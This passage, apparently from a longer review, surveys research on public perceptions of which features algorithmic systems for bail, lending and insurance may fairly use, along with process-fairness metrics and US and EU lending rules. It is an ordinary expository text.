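| Human available from the start | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias check | 6.8 |

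Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply and appeals correct half of all wrongful rejections. Then 50 people get the right decision through an appeal if the error rate is 10 per cent, and 150 do if it is 30 per cent. Someone who values appeals only for correcting mistakes should value them three times as much at the higher error rate.

The jobseekers didn't value safeguards more when error rates were higher. The researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction for an appeal and for the option to ask for a human from the start, and of more than five points for explanations and bias checks. The value of human involvement was about 29 points at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent and 24 points at 30 per cent.

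This counts against the idea that people want appeals only to fix errors, though it has other possible explanations. Jobseekers may have thought that a company that wrongly rejects 30 per cent of good applicants would handle appeals badly too. Some may also have compared the two systems by counting the protections marked "available" for each, without thinking about how the protections and the error rate interact. Every system in the experiment made mistakes, so nobody had to say whether they would want an appeal against a system that was never wrong.

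### The same results by another route

To show that people care about the process itself, researchers have to vary it while people know that the results stay the same. One experiment did this by varying who made risk predictions, and participants thought identical predictions were less fair when they came from a model than when they came from a human analyst. The conjoint experiment supports this, because jobseekers valued a human decision even when the systems had the same stated rate of wrongful rejections.

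The evidence about features is more mixed. Harrison's participants often accepted the use of race to avoid unequal mistakes, so many of them did not treat a race-blind process as an absolute requirement. But a substantial minority still chose the race-blind model after seeing that it made more mistakes about one group, and some of Nyarko's respondents similarly stuck with a race-blind tool. If these people believed what they read, they cared enough about the process to accept a worse result.

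Many people probably do care which features a system uses, apart from the results, but will set that concern aside if the results are bad enough. How strongly they care is much harder to tell, because people make assumptions about whatever a question leaves out. Someone who calls Record Bank unfair may object to judging a borrower by her father's convictions, or may assume that a bank with such a rule must turn away too many Black applicants. To find out, a researcher would have to show this person that Record Bank and Income Bank have exactly the same results and ask again, which none of these experiments did.

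## Do the answers depend on who is asked and how?

People's assumptions about a bail program or a bank may depend on their politics, whether they have ever been in court, or what the researcher shows them. Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, but mostly for bail and mostly with small groups of Americans.

### Liberals and conservatives on bail

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* reports a December 2021 survey of 329 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers used the bail scenario from 2017 but asked about eight of the nine features from the 2016 ratings. Paid survey-takers tend to be liberal, so they ran extra rounds for conservatives, and for people who had served on a jury, been in prison or been the victim of a crime. Even so, 51 per cent of the final sample were liberal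 and 25 per cent conservative, and only about 19 people were Black.

The researchers then estimated how ratings vary with each characteristic of the respondents when the others stay the same. The table applies their estimates to two imaginary women, one very liberal and one very conservative. Both are under 25 and not white, and neither has a degree or has had any contact with the courts.

| Feature | Very liberal | Very conservative | Difference |
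|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 5.4 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Description of the charge | 5.7 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Degree of the charge | 5.7 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.1 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 3.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Age | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Gender | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Race | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Fairness ratings depend far more on the feature than on the politics of the person rating it. The liberal woman and the conservative woman both rate prior offences more than four points above race, while their ratings differ by about one point on average. All five political groups in the survey ranked the features in nearly the same order. But for features in the middle of the list, one point can change the verdict. The liberal woman finds it mildly unfair to count juvenile misdemeanours and the conservative woman finds it fair, so a survey's verdict on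 such a feature could depend on how many conservatives take part. The conservative woman's ratings are less certain because few respondents were very conservative.

The researchers had expected this pattern, because American conservatives tend to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions. That would explain the large gap over juvenile records, since people can easily disagree about how much a child is to blame. It doesn't explain why conservatives also gave race a higher rating. Perhaps they objected less to the program as a whole. Asking the same people about a judge who considers the same eight facts would help settle this.

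Other characteristics mattered little. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point higher than others did, but they didn't give higher ratings in general. Older people gave slightly higher ratings, but only when the researchers left politics out of the calculation. People also didn't seem to be defending their own group. Young respondents were no more opposed than others to using age, nor were women to using gender or people of colour to using race.

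People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points less fair. Only about 48 respondents had attended one. Excluding political views, the researchers tested 72 combinations of a respondent's characteristic and a feature. About four would look significant by chance alone, and three did, namely the two for bail hearings and the one for men and race. The result for juvenile felonies is the strongest of the three and deserves another test. An earlier draft of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* also reported that white respondents thought it less fair to use juvenile felonies. The final version gives the same estimate, but with a slightly larger margin of error that makes it no longer significant.

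### Few differences across six domains

Albach looked for similar effects in all six domains, using age, education, income, gender and ethnicity to predict people's answers. After a correction for the large number of tests, 5 of 504 possible effects on fairness verdicts and 16 of 4,032 on property ratings were significant. One of the five effects on verdicts was that more educated respondents were more likely to think it fair for a bank to consider gender. The other four were that Black respondents were more likely to approve of using current charges in bail, health conditions in hospital care, and income and employment status in lending.

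Hardly anyone objected to those four features, so the effects may be due to chance. The thesis's figures imply that about 22 Black respondents judged loans. If 98 per cent of all people accept the use of income, a group of 22 has a 64 per cent chance of containing no objectors. Albach estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing answers. This method can't add an objector to a group that has none, so a chance absence of objectors may look like a real difference. Albach also suspected that the significant effects all pointed in the same direction because so few answers were "unfair".

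Because 68 per cent of the respondents were white and 59 per cent male, Albach repeated the main analyses without white respondents and then without men. Property ratings still predicted verdicts well, both within and across domains. The results differed only in which property mattered most, for hospital care when white respondents were excluded and for insurance when men were excluded. In that hospital care analysis, even relevance no longer had a significant weight in the full formula.

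These results do not establish that women or people of colour reason differently about these decisions. The remaining groups were small, and with two checks in each of six domains, a couple of odd results are not surprising. A better test would recruit equally large groups and compare their weights directly.

### Who is missing from the samples

Albach defended the sample by pointing out that the unemployment-aid group included 34 Black respondents, as many as a representative sample of 243 Americans would contain. But even a representative sample can include too few members of a minority to show much about their views. If half of those 34 people approve of a feature, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

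Who is asked matters because the people a system judges are often a minority of the public. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, about who should decide welfare claims. Public servants took eight weeks; the AI program was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Among the 506 who answered from their own point of view, welfare claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than everyone else's, and the gap was almost 13 points for some combinations of speed and error.

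Claimants made up about a fifth of the sample, so they lowered the overall average by only about 1.2 points, and their objections would be easy to miss from the average alone. To learn what claimants or defendants think, researchers have to recruit enough of them and report their answers separately.

The survey was about who decides, not which features count, and a gap of six points in 100 is modest. People who have been through a process may judge it differently for more than one reason. A former defendant might know how easily a teenager picks up a criminal record, and others should want to hear that. He might also resent a decision that went against him, as the Mechanical Turk workers did when an algorithm "failed" them.

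### Does it matter that a computer is involved?

In Albach's pilot, 50 participants rated 16 features from bail, hospital care, loans and unemployment aid. Some read that machine learning programs help with the decision, and the others read about a human decision with no mention of computers. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The pilot had about 25 people per version and corrected for multiple tests, so it could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more on the seven-point scale. It therefore rules out only a very large effect, and would probably have missed one as large as the one-point gap between very liberal and very conservative Americans. In other experiments, people clearly preferred human decisions. This doesn't contradict the pilot, because a person may want a human to decide and still think the same information is fair for a human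 or an algorithm to use.

### Voting with a chart in view

Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) changed the method more in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*. They put 90 American Mechanical Turk workers into chatrooms run by a bot and asked them to vote on 11 features for predicting reoffending, excluding any they thought would introduce unwanted bias. The bot showed a chart of how reoffending varied with each feature. Nine charts used real data from Broward County. The researchers made up the other two, one showing that left-handed defendants reoffended more and the other that tall defendants did.

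Age was second only to prior charges, with 87 per cent of votes for including it, against 93 per cent. In the 2016 ratings, 44 per cent of people had called age fair, or 61 per cent when they assumed it made the estimate more accurate. The chart very likely made a difference, although voting to include a feature is not quite the same as calling it fair. One participant wrote about race: "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie." But only 13 per cent of votes were for including the defendant's dominant hand, even though its chart also showed a clear trend. People seem to trust a chart more when they can think of a reason for the pattern.

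Thirty participants worked alone, and the others worked in groups of three. Half of the groups had a randomly chosen leader who decided when to move on. If a group's private votes differed, the members discussed the feature and voted again. People changed their minds in 30 per cent of these second votes in groups with a leader, and in 15 per cent in groups without one.

Some participants had good reasons for changing their minds during discussion. One pointed out that drunk driving can be a felony in one state and a misdemeanour in another, and the rest of the group began to doubt whether a program should use the degree of the charge. But discussion also puts pressure on people to agree. In 25 of the 30 cases where a divided group became unanimous, the third member adopted the view of the other two, which could be due to conformity as easily as to better arguments.

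Groups agreed with the overall majority more often (86 per cent with a leader and 81 per cent without) than individuals did (73 per cent), and more diverse groups agreed with it more than less diverse ones. This is partly circular, because two thirds of the people who made up that majority were in groups. Both kinds of group produced a majority for leaving race out, but people working alone did not. The format may have caused this difference, though with 30 people in each condition it could be chance.

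### Text or dots

Two years later, van Berkel and colleagues varied how they displayed the data. They analysed the answers of 75 Prolific users, who each judged features for predicting both reoffending and loan repayment. Some saw scatterplots with one dot per person, and others read a short summary of the same data.

Showing text instead of a scatterplot made people less likely to include some features and more likely to include others. According to the published estimates, if someone in the loan scenario had a 50 per cent chance of including a feature after seeing a scatterplot, text would lower that chance to about 31 per cent for age but raise it to about 68 per cent for the loan amount. It isn't clear why. Several participants found the scatterplots hard to read, so they may have relied on what they already believed. The loan data also contained no ages, so the researchers derived them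 from incomes, which means the chart of age actually showed income.

In one survey, women gave the features an average fairness rating of 53 out of 100 and men gave them 65, and people with more education gave lower ratings than people with less. The December 2021 bail survey had more than four times as many respondents and found neither difference in its overall ratings. The earlier analysis seems to have treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

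### Judging an imagined system

Some participants in the display experiment complained that they knew too little, including one who wanted to know what the loans were for and what else the algorithm considered. Other people fill in missing details themselves. In the 2019 chatrooms, the bot described the COMPAS scores only as numbers that correspond to a defendant's risk, but one participant explained that the score was "an assessment done by professionals" and "pretty scientific".

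In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) propose that people generally judge whether a system is fair by comparing it with their mental model of which features it uses and how it reaches decisions. Someone with enough time and interest may build this model from detailed information, while someone in a hurry relies on simple cues. Either way, the model can be wrong, so a lender could meet a criterion such as equal error rates and still seem unfair to its customers.

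This is a hypothesis from a project that has not yet collected data, but it fits several earlier results. Some of Harrison's participants refused to believe that a race-blind model ignored race, so they were judging a different model from the one described. In the 2017 bail survey, the researchers themselves gave an inaccurate description, because most of the unpopular features they described were not part of the score that Broward's pretrial unit used.

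The hypothesis could explain almost any rating unless researchers measure people's mental models separately. They could ask customers to rate a lender's program and say what they think it considers, then describe the real program and ask for a second rating. If Lindermayr and colleagues are right, ratings should change most among people who guessed wrong.

### What holds up, and where

People's ranking of bail features is the most consistent result. It was almost the same in December 2021 as in 2016, despite a different website and answer scale. The two samples in the 2017 survey also ranked their ten features similarly. The main exception is age, which rose to second place when people saw charts. The usual ranking therefore seems to describe what people think before they see data.

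The share of people who call a feature fair is much less stable. It varies with respondents' politics, and the 2017 census-matched sample called features fair more often than the Mechanical Turk workers did. Findings about which features people consider fairer are therefore more reliable than the exact percentage who approve of any one feature.

The link between relevance and fairness has also held across most of the domains and samples studied, but replicating it doesn't show what people mean by "relevant".

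None of these surveys was designed to measure opinion outside the United States and Europe, so their findings remain untested elsewhere. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise the field for this and present a questionnaire for Bangladesh. It is in Bangla and English, and people with low literacy can get help in person. The researchers planned to reach 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas, and were still collecting answers in August 2025. The questions cover ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants, but not bail, lending, insurance or unemployment aid.

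Rasel and colleagues discuss more relevant interviews, with 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan platforms in India. These borrowers often accepted intrusive data collection because they had few alternatives, so their acceptance doesn't mean they thought it was fair.

If people everywhere judge a feature mainly by its relevance, their verdicts should still differ between countries. Where relatives routinely guarantee each other's loans, a father's unpaid debts may be a good clue to whether his daughter can repay hers, and she might expect the bank to ask about them.

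## What does a predictor lose if it uses only features that people accept?

A court or bank could respect public opinion by leaving out the features most people reject, but its predictions might get worse. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured this loss in 2016 by turning the answers to their survey into one score for a whole predictor and comparing that score with the predictor's accuracy.

### One objection is enough

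They define the process fairness of a predictor as the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its features. Suppose ten people judge three features for a bail program:

| Person | Prior offences | Juvenile record | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | fair | fair | fair |
| 5 to 7 | fair | fair | unfair |
| 8 and 9 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 10 | unfair | unfair | fair |

A program that uses only prior offences scores 0.9, because nine of the ten people accept that feature. Adding the juvenile record lowers the score to 0.7, because persons 8 and 9 object to it. Adding age lowers it to 0.4, because only the first four people accept all three features. This score is much stricter than the average approval of the three features, which is 70 per cent.

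Adding a feature can never raise the score, and the score can never exceed the approval rate of the least popular feature. Programs that use many features therefore tend to score low. If a program uses 100 features, each with 99 per cent approval, and objections to different features are unrelated, only about 37 per cent of people will accept them all (0.99 to the power of 100).

The researchers also defined two variants that take account of a feature's measured effects. The first covers features that make the predictor more accurate, and uses people's answers about whether a feature is fair to use if it improves accuracy. The second does the same for features that increase disparity between groups, using people's answers about whether a feature is fair to use if it has that effect.

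### 512 predictors

The nine features in the Broward County data can form 512 sets, including the empty one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each set to predict reoffending, using half the defendants for training and half for testing. They calculated each set's process fairness from the ratings of their 100 Mechanical Turk workers.

They measured outcome unfairness by comparing how often the predictor wrongly flags white and non-white defendants who don't reoffend, and how often it misses those who do, then adding the two gaps. Gaps of 13 and 10 percentage points, for example, would add up to 0.23. The worst possible total is 2.

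| Features used | Accuracy | Process fairness | Process fairness, accuracy variant | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 63.0% | 0.95 | 0.97 | Small |
| Prior offences, age, race, gender and two juvenile features | 68.1% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The last row shows the most accurate of the 512 predictors. It is correct for 681 of every 1,000 defendants, compared with 630 for a predictor that uses only prior offences and 556 for one that uses no information and predicts the same for everyone. Prior offences, which almost everyone accepts as a feature, therefore provide about 60 per cent of the possible improvement on their own.

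Only 12 of the 100 workers accepted all six features of the most accurate predictor. That is low, but if their objections had been unrelated, we would expect only about one. Of the 21 people who accepted race, 12 also accepted the other five features, so some people seem to accept nearly anything that might help. (The paper is inconsistent about this predictor, because it elsewhere gives 66.9 per cent as the highest accuracy of any set that includes race.)

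The researchers also report that predictors with process fairness above 0.90 are at most 64.5 per cent accurate. This can't be true of the basic measure, because prior offences alone is the only non-empty feature set that scores above 0.90 on it. The figure probably comes from the accuracy variant, on which more than 90 per cent of people also approve of using the descriptions of the charge.

In the 2018 version of the study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues looked for the most accurate set of features at each permitted level of unfairness. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed prior offences, slowly as they allowed the current charge and juvenile felonies, and sharply again when they allowed age. At that point the best set consisted only of prior offences and age. Further features, including race and sex, added little. Most of the accuracy that a predictor loses by using only popular features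 therefore comes from leaving out the defendant's age, which is an unpopular feature.

In both versions, predictors with high process fairness also had fairly equal error rates. The researchers attributed this to the popular features in their data containing little information about race, and they did not expect the pattern to hold in general. The pattern also comes from few predictors. By the 2016 ratings, any feature set with process fairness above 0.44 must exclude age, gender and race, which leaves at most 64 of the 512 sets, all based on criminal records and charges.

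### Too many sets to try

The police data that the researchers used in 2018 had 30 features, which can form more than a billion sets. They avoided training a predictor on each set by using the fact that, in general, the more features a predictor already has, the fewer new objectors another one brings. Among the ten imaginary raters, adding the juvenile record to prior offences loses raters 8 and 9, but adding it to prior offences and age loses nobody, because both already object to age. Mathematicians call a quantity that grows this way submodular, and fast methods exist for choosing items when such a quantity must be kept low.

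The method assigns each feature a fixed amount of unfairness based on the features selected so far, then looks for the most accurate set whose total unfairness stays within the permitted limit. It then recalculates those amounts based on the new set and repeats the search.

The method's mathematical guarantees require accuracy to show diminishing returns too, which it does only roughly. The researchers therefore compared the fast method's results with a search of all 512 feature sets in the Broward data and all 65,536 sets built from the 16 most informative police features. The method came close to the best possible result in both. When they instead used it to find the fairest set that reached a required accuracy, its choice sometimes fell short, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points.

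### A penalty without a survey

In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021) proposed a method that needs no survey. Their program adds features to a model one at a time, scoring each as accuracy − weight × unfairness, where the designer sets the weight. Accuracy here means how well the model ranks people who have the predicted outcome above people who don't.

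Suppose adding one feature would bring accuracy to 0.75 and unfairness to 0.10, and adding another would bring them to 0.72 and 0.02. If unfairness has a weight of 0, the program picks the first feature because it gives higher accuracy. With a weight of 1, the program subtracts the full unfairness from accuracy, so the first feature scores 0.65 and the second 0.70, and it picks the second.

Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on four data sets, with three kinds of model and six statistical definitions of unfairness. For most combinations, a higher weight made the model less unfair but somewhat less accurate, and the program chose sensitive features less often. In a few cases with little unfairness to begin with, the weight changed neither unfairness nor accuracy.

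Although the title calls this method procedurally fair, its penalty depends on a model's results, not on what people think of its features. Using a father's criminal record would bring no penalty if it led to equal results for each group, as it does at Record Bank, but the method could heavily penalise a model for using prior offences, which nearly everyone accepts, if the results were unequal.

### Same features, different logic

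Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that surveys about features cover only what goes into a model, not how the model uses it. They also point out that surveys are expensive, hard to repeat for every new task and likely to produce different results in different populations.

An invented lender shows what they have in mind. A man and a woman have each missed one payment and held the same job for five years, and its model calculates their risk of default like this:

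| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 12 | 12 |
| Missed payment | +15 | +8 |
| Five years in the same job | −5 | +2 |
| Risk score | 22 | 22 |

The results are equal, and most people would accept the use of both facts about the applicants. But the model counts a steady job in the man's favour and against the woman. Its process is therefore unfair by the definition of Wang and colleagues, which requires similar logic for similar people from different groups.

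To measure this, they pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other group. They then do the same starting from the other group, which gives 100 pairs. A technique called SHAP divides each person's prediction among the features, much as the table does. A statistical test then shuffles the group labels many times. The model's score is the share of shuffles in which the two groups' feature contributions differ at least as much as they do with the real labels. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a model fails if it scores 0.05 or less.

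An ordinary neural network trained on seven features from the Broward data, including race, scored 0.62 on average and passed, even though survey respondents reject race more than any other feature. Wang and colleagues call this a counterexample to the definition that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed.

This network is a counterexample only for people who already agree that fairness means similar logic. Someone who thinks a court should never consider race will object to the network however it uses the information. Record Bank would also pass the new measure, because it applies its rule about fathers the same way to everyone. The measure captures something that surveys of features miss, but it can't replace them, because it doesn't assess whether a piece of information belongs in the decision.

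Passing the test is also fairly weak evidence of similar logic, because it means only that the test found no clear difference. With fewer pairs, the test missed unfairness in models that the researchers had deliberately made unfair. Small data sets can also make a fair model look unfair. On a German credit data set with 1,000 people, a supposedly fair model scored only 0.53, because many of the matched people were not very similar.

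To check their measure, the researchers needed models they knew to be fair. They built these using only features weakly correlated with sex, race or marital status. This relied on an assumption they criticise, that fair inputs make a fair process.

In a follow-up study, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) penalized models during training when the explanations for their predictions differed between similar people in two groups. The last row for each data set below gives the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

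| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of seven data sets** | | |
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Similarity of logic | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Gap between groups | 19.1 | 12.2 |
| **Broward data only** | | |
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Similarity of logic | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gap between groups | 23.9 | 26.1 |

On average, using similar logic for everyone reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and made outcomes more equal. In the Broward data, accuracy didn't fall, but the gap between the groups widened slightly. A model can apply the same logic to everyone and still flag one group more often if the groups' records differ.

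The researchers also tried training models to flag equal shares of each group. This narrowed the gap by favouring the disadvantaged group, and the Broward model, which had passed the test of similar logic, now failed it. An office may therefore have to choose between equal results and equal treatment of similar people.

### Accepted features that reveal rejected ones

Removing a feature doesn't always remove its information. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men work part-time. Guessing that every part-time worker is a woman and everyone else is a man would be correct for 160 of the 200 applicants, so working hours are a proxy for sex. If the bank drops sex but keeps working hours, its process fairness may rise a lot, but the model can still treat most women differently from most men.

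Wang and colleagues looked for proxies by comparing the two groups' SHAP contributions one feature at a time. Their method flagged sex every time in a widely used set of American census records, and also "relationship", whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". It found the proxy every time in artificial data where they had planted one. Removing the flagged features and retraining lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points over nine data sets, and by 0.1 points in the Broward data.

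Dropping unpopular features from the Broward data lowers accuracy by several points. Removing proxies seems to lower it less, but the method for doing so flags only features that work differently for the two groups, an average of one or two in that data. It can leave age in the model even if many people object to it.

Many weak proxies can together reveal as much as a single strong one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues described the popular Broward features as having very little connection to race, while Wang and colleagues found features in the same data so strongly correlated with race that they had to raise the correlation they allowed for a "fair" feature from 0.10 to 0.20. Both descriptions can be right, because a correlation of 0.15 is small but larger than those in the other data sets.

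Small correlations can still go with large gaps in outcomes. When Wang and colleagues used only the three Broward features that met the relaxed limit, the gaps in error rates between Black defendants and others totaled about 0.30. For the most accurate predictor in the 2016 study, which used race itself, the gaps totaled 0.23. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and grouped defendants differently, but avoiding race and its closest proxies doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

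Weakening the influence of proxies is the most common way to reduce bias in hiring, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But measurements of how much each feature adds to a model's bias are rare, according to *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026). Without them, a designer can't tell which accepted features add bias. The disparity variant of process fairness helps a little, because it uses the lower approval people give a feature if it increases disparity. Even so, a court could hardly drop prior offences for being a proxy for race, since most of the predictor's accuracy depends on them.

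### Can leaving a feature out seem unfair?

A bail program that uses no features has perfect process fairness, but it is wrong about 444 of every 1,000 defendants. Few people would call that a fair way to decide who goes to jail. This fits Albach and Wright's suggestion that dropping a useful but unpopular feature can make a system seem less fair.

A lender that redlines by judging applicants on address alone could never improve its process fairness score by also considering income and credit history, even though that would be fairer to reliable borrowers in poor districts. The score also rests on the assumption that people's opinion of a set of features follows from their opinion of each one. But some people Nyarko and colleagues surveyed may have thought it fairer to consider arrests together with race than arrests alone, because considering race could correct for biased policing.

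The 2016 ratings count against Albach and Wright's argument, at least as a general rule. Even on the accuracy variant, only 34 per cent of people accepted every feature of the most accurate predictor, while 97 per cent accepted prior offences alone. But people judged one feature at a time, and nobody told them that using prior offences alone would mean about 50 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. Some might have changed their minds if they had known.

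Accuracy is a much stronger argument for using age than for using race. In 2016, more people accepted age when asked to suppose that it improved accuracy, and in the later chatroom experiment, more accepted it after seeing a chart of reoffending by age. Most people still rejected race even if it improved accuracy, and leaving it out reduces accuracy only slightly. Reoffending becomes less common with age, so a program that ignores age will tend to overestimate the risk from a 50-year-old who has the same record as a 20-year-old. An older man kept in jail because of that overestimate has reason to call the omission unfair.

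## Should lawmakers and designers follow public opinion about features?

An older man kept in jail because a program ignores his age has a complaint against whoever decided to leave age out. In lending and insurance, legislators, regulators and courts have already made many of the decisions about which features to exclude, and the features they forbid only partly match those that survey respondents reject.

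### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance (Justice Department, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, writes the detailed regulation. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally allows lenders to consider any other information they obtain, including an applicant's immigration status.

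The regulation allows some uses even of the forbidden grounds. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender's data suggest 10 points for people under 30, 20 points for those aged 30 to 61 and 15 points for those over 61. The lender may keep the scores for the two younger groups but must give the oldest group at least 20 points. A survey question about whether it is fair to use age can't capture a rule like this, because the question doesn't mention who gains.

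Other provisions address complaints like those people made in the surveys. A lender must judge income from part-time work by the applicant's actual circumstances, not by statistics about part-time workers. A lender that considers credit history must also consider, if the applicant asks, any information suggesting that the history misrepresents them. If the woman whose ex-husband paid the childcare bill late asked, the lender would have to consider her explanation.

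Until July 2026 the regulation also included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if its practice harmed one group more and it couldn't justify the practice. The CFPB removed this test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). A neutral-looking criterion such as a postcode now breaches the regulation only if a lender intends it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. The regulation now deals almost entirely with process fairness, and a lender can comply with it however unequal the results are.

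The change may not last, because four organisations sued in May 2026. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it has applied since 21 July. The written arguments will continue into January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog.

The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, so the comments don't show what most Americans think. But in the 2016 bail ratings, approval of most features fell when they increased disparity, which also suggests that many people care about effects as well as intentions.

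### Insurance and consumer credit in Europe

In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled against pricing insurance by sex. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to charge a man and a woman the same premium if their other details are the same (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026, *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*). Insurers may still use real risk factors that correlate with sex. If men drive more powerful cars and those cars cause more claims, an insurer may charge for engine power, and men will pay more on average. Insurers may not use a feature that has no effect on claims and only reveals the customer's sex. Survey respondents make a similar distinction between facts that bear on a decision and facts that don't.

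The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit specifies what information lenders may use, instead of only listing what they may not. In the text published by the Council of the EU, lenders must judge applicants on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". They may not use the special categories of data in EU privacy law, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, or take information from social networks. They can't rely on credit history alone. If a computer processes the data, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

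The directive excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), through national laws that countries had to adopt a year earlier. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to report that they had fully adopted these laws, according to Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Borrowers in some countries may therefore have to wait for these protections.

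### Where law and opinion differ

The next table compares both sets of lending rules with the average fairness ratings from Kiviat's 2019 survey of Americans, on a scale from 1 to 5. The EU entries are based on a plain reading of the directive, which doesn't name most of these items.

| Data about a borrower | Fairness rating | US federal regulation | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report or score | 3.82 | Allowed | Allowed, but not alone |
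| Income | 3.58 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Zip code | 2.37 | Allowed, unless an intentional stand-in | Not allowed |
| Social media use | 1.99 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Grocery purchases | 1.97 | Allowed | Unclear |
| Sex | 1.94 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Websites visited | 1.92 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.86 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

(Groceries are unclear because what a household spends on food is an expense, but what it buys may not count as a financial circumstance.)

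American law prohibits far fewer kinds of data than Americans object to. It forbids lenders to use race and sex but lets them use browsing history, which people disliked about as much. The European directive is very close to the opinions of Kiviat's American respondents. All six types of lending data that they rated above the midpoint concern income, credit or bills, and none of the ten they rated below it is clearly financial.

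European law also restricts insurers less than public opinion would. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues conclude that it offers little protection against the practices their Dutch respondents called unfair. Anti-discrimination law covers characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, but not house numbers. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves out types of insurance other than health and life. Privacy law may limit how much data an insurer collects, but it doesn't ban basing prices on unusual correlations.

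Most American states let car insurers use credit scores to set prices, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts have long banned the practice. In Kiviat's survey, only 36 per cent of Americans thought it fair, so the states with a ban are closer to national opinion, at least as she measured it.

The law sometimes forbids what many people accept. US lenders can't hold marital status against an applicant, yet Albach's respondents disagreed about marital and family status in lending more than about any other feature. In the American insurance industry's 2023 survey, 42 per cent said it was fair to use gender in car insurance, which EU law forbids. Neither ban would have passed if lawmakers had waited for public consensus.

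### Reasons to listen

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, give a practical reason why public opinion about procedures matters. People who think an authority acts fairly are more likely to regard it as legitimate and to obey the law. For example, a defendant who thinks a judge jailed his friend because of the friend's school grades may see less reason to cooperate with the court.

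The research behind this claim is mostly about how police and courts treat people and reach decisions, not which features a program uses. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own experiment was about how much of a decision to leave to a machine, and it measured opinions, not obedience. They also cite evidence that people see fair procedures as legitimate partly because they expect such procedures to produce accurate outcomes. A court that dropped a useful feature to please the public could therefore lose some of the legitimacy it hoped to gain, if people noticed the extra mistakes.

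The practical argument is also awkward because, if all that matters is whether people think a procedure is fair, an office can satisfy them by hiding the features they dislike. Poland's labour ministry kept its scoring of the unemployed secret until a court case forced it to publish.

The other reason is democratic, and it doesn't have this problem. A democratic government should respond to what citizens want from its procedures, and it can't do that honestly if it conceals those procedures. This reason applies most clearly to courts and employment offices, which act in the public's name and which people can't avoid. It is weaker for a private lender with many competitors. Car insurance falls in between, because drivers can choose their insurer but usually can't go without insurance.

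Ordinary people may also notice things that designers miss. Kiviat's respondents listed many innocent reasons for moving house, and a chatroom participant pointed out that states classify drunk driving differently. Designers can check these points whether or not most people agree with them.

### Reasons for caution

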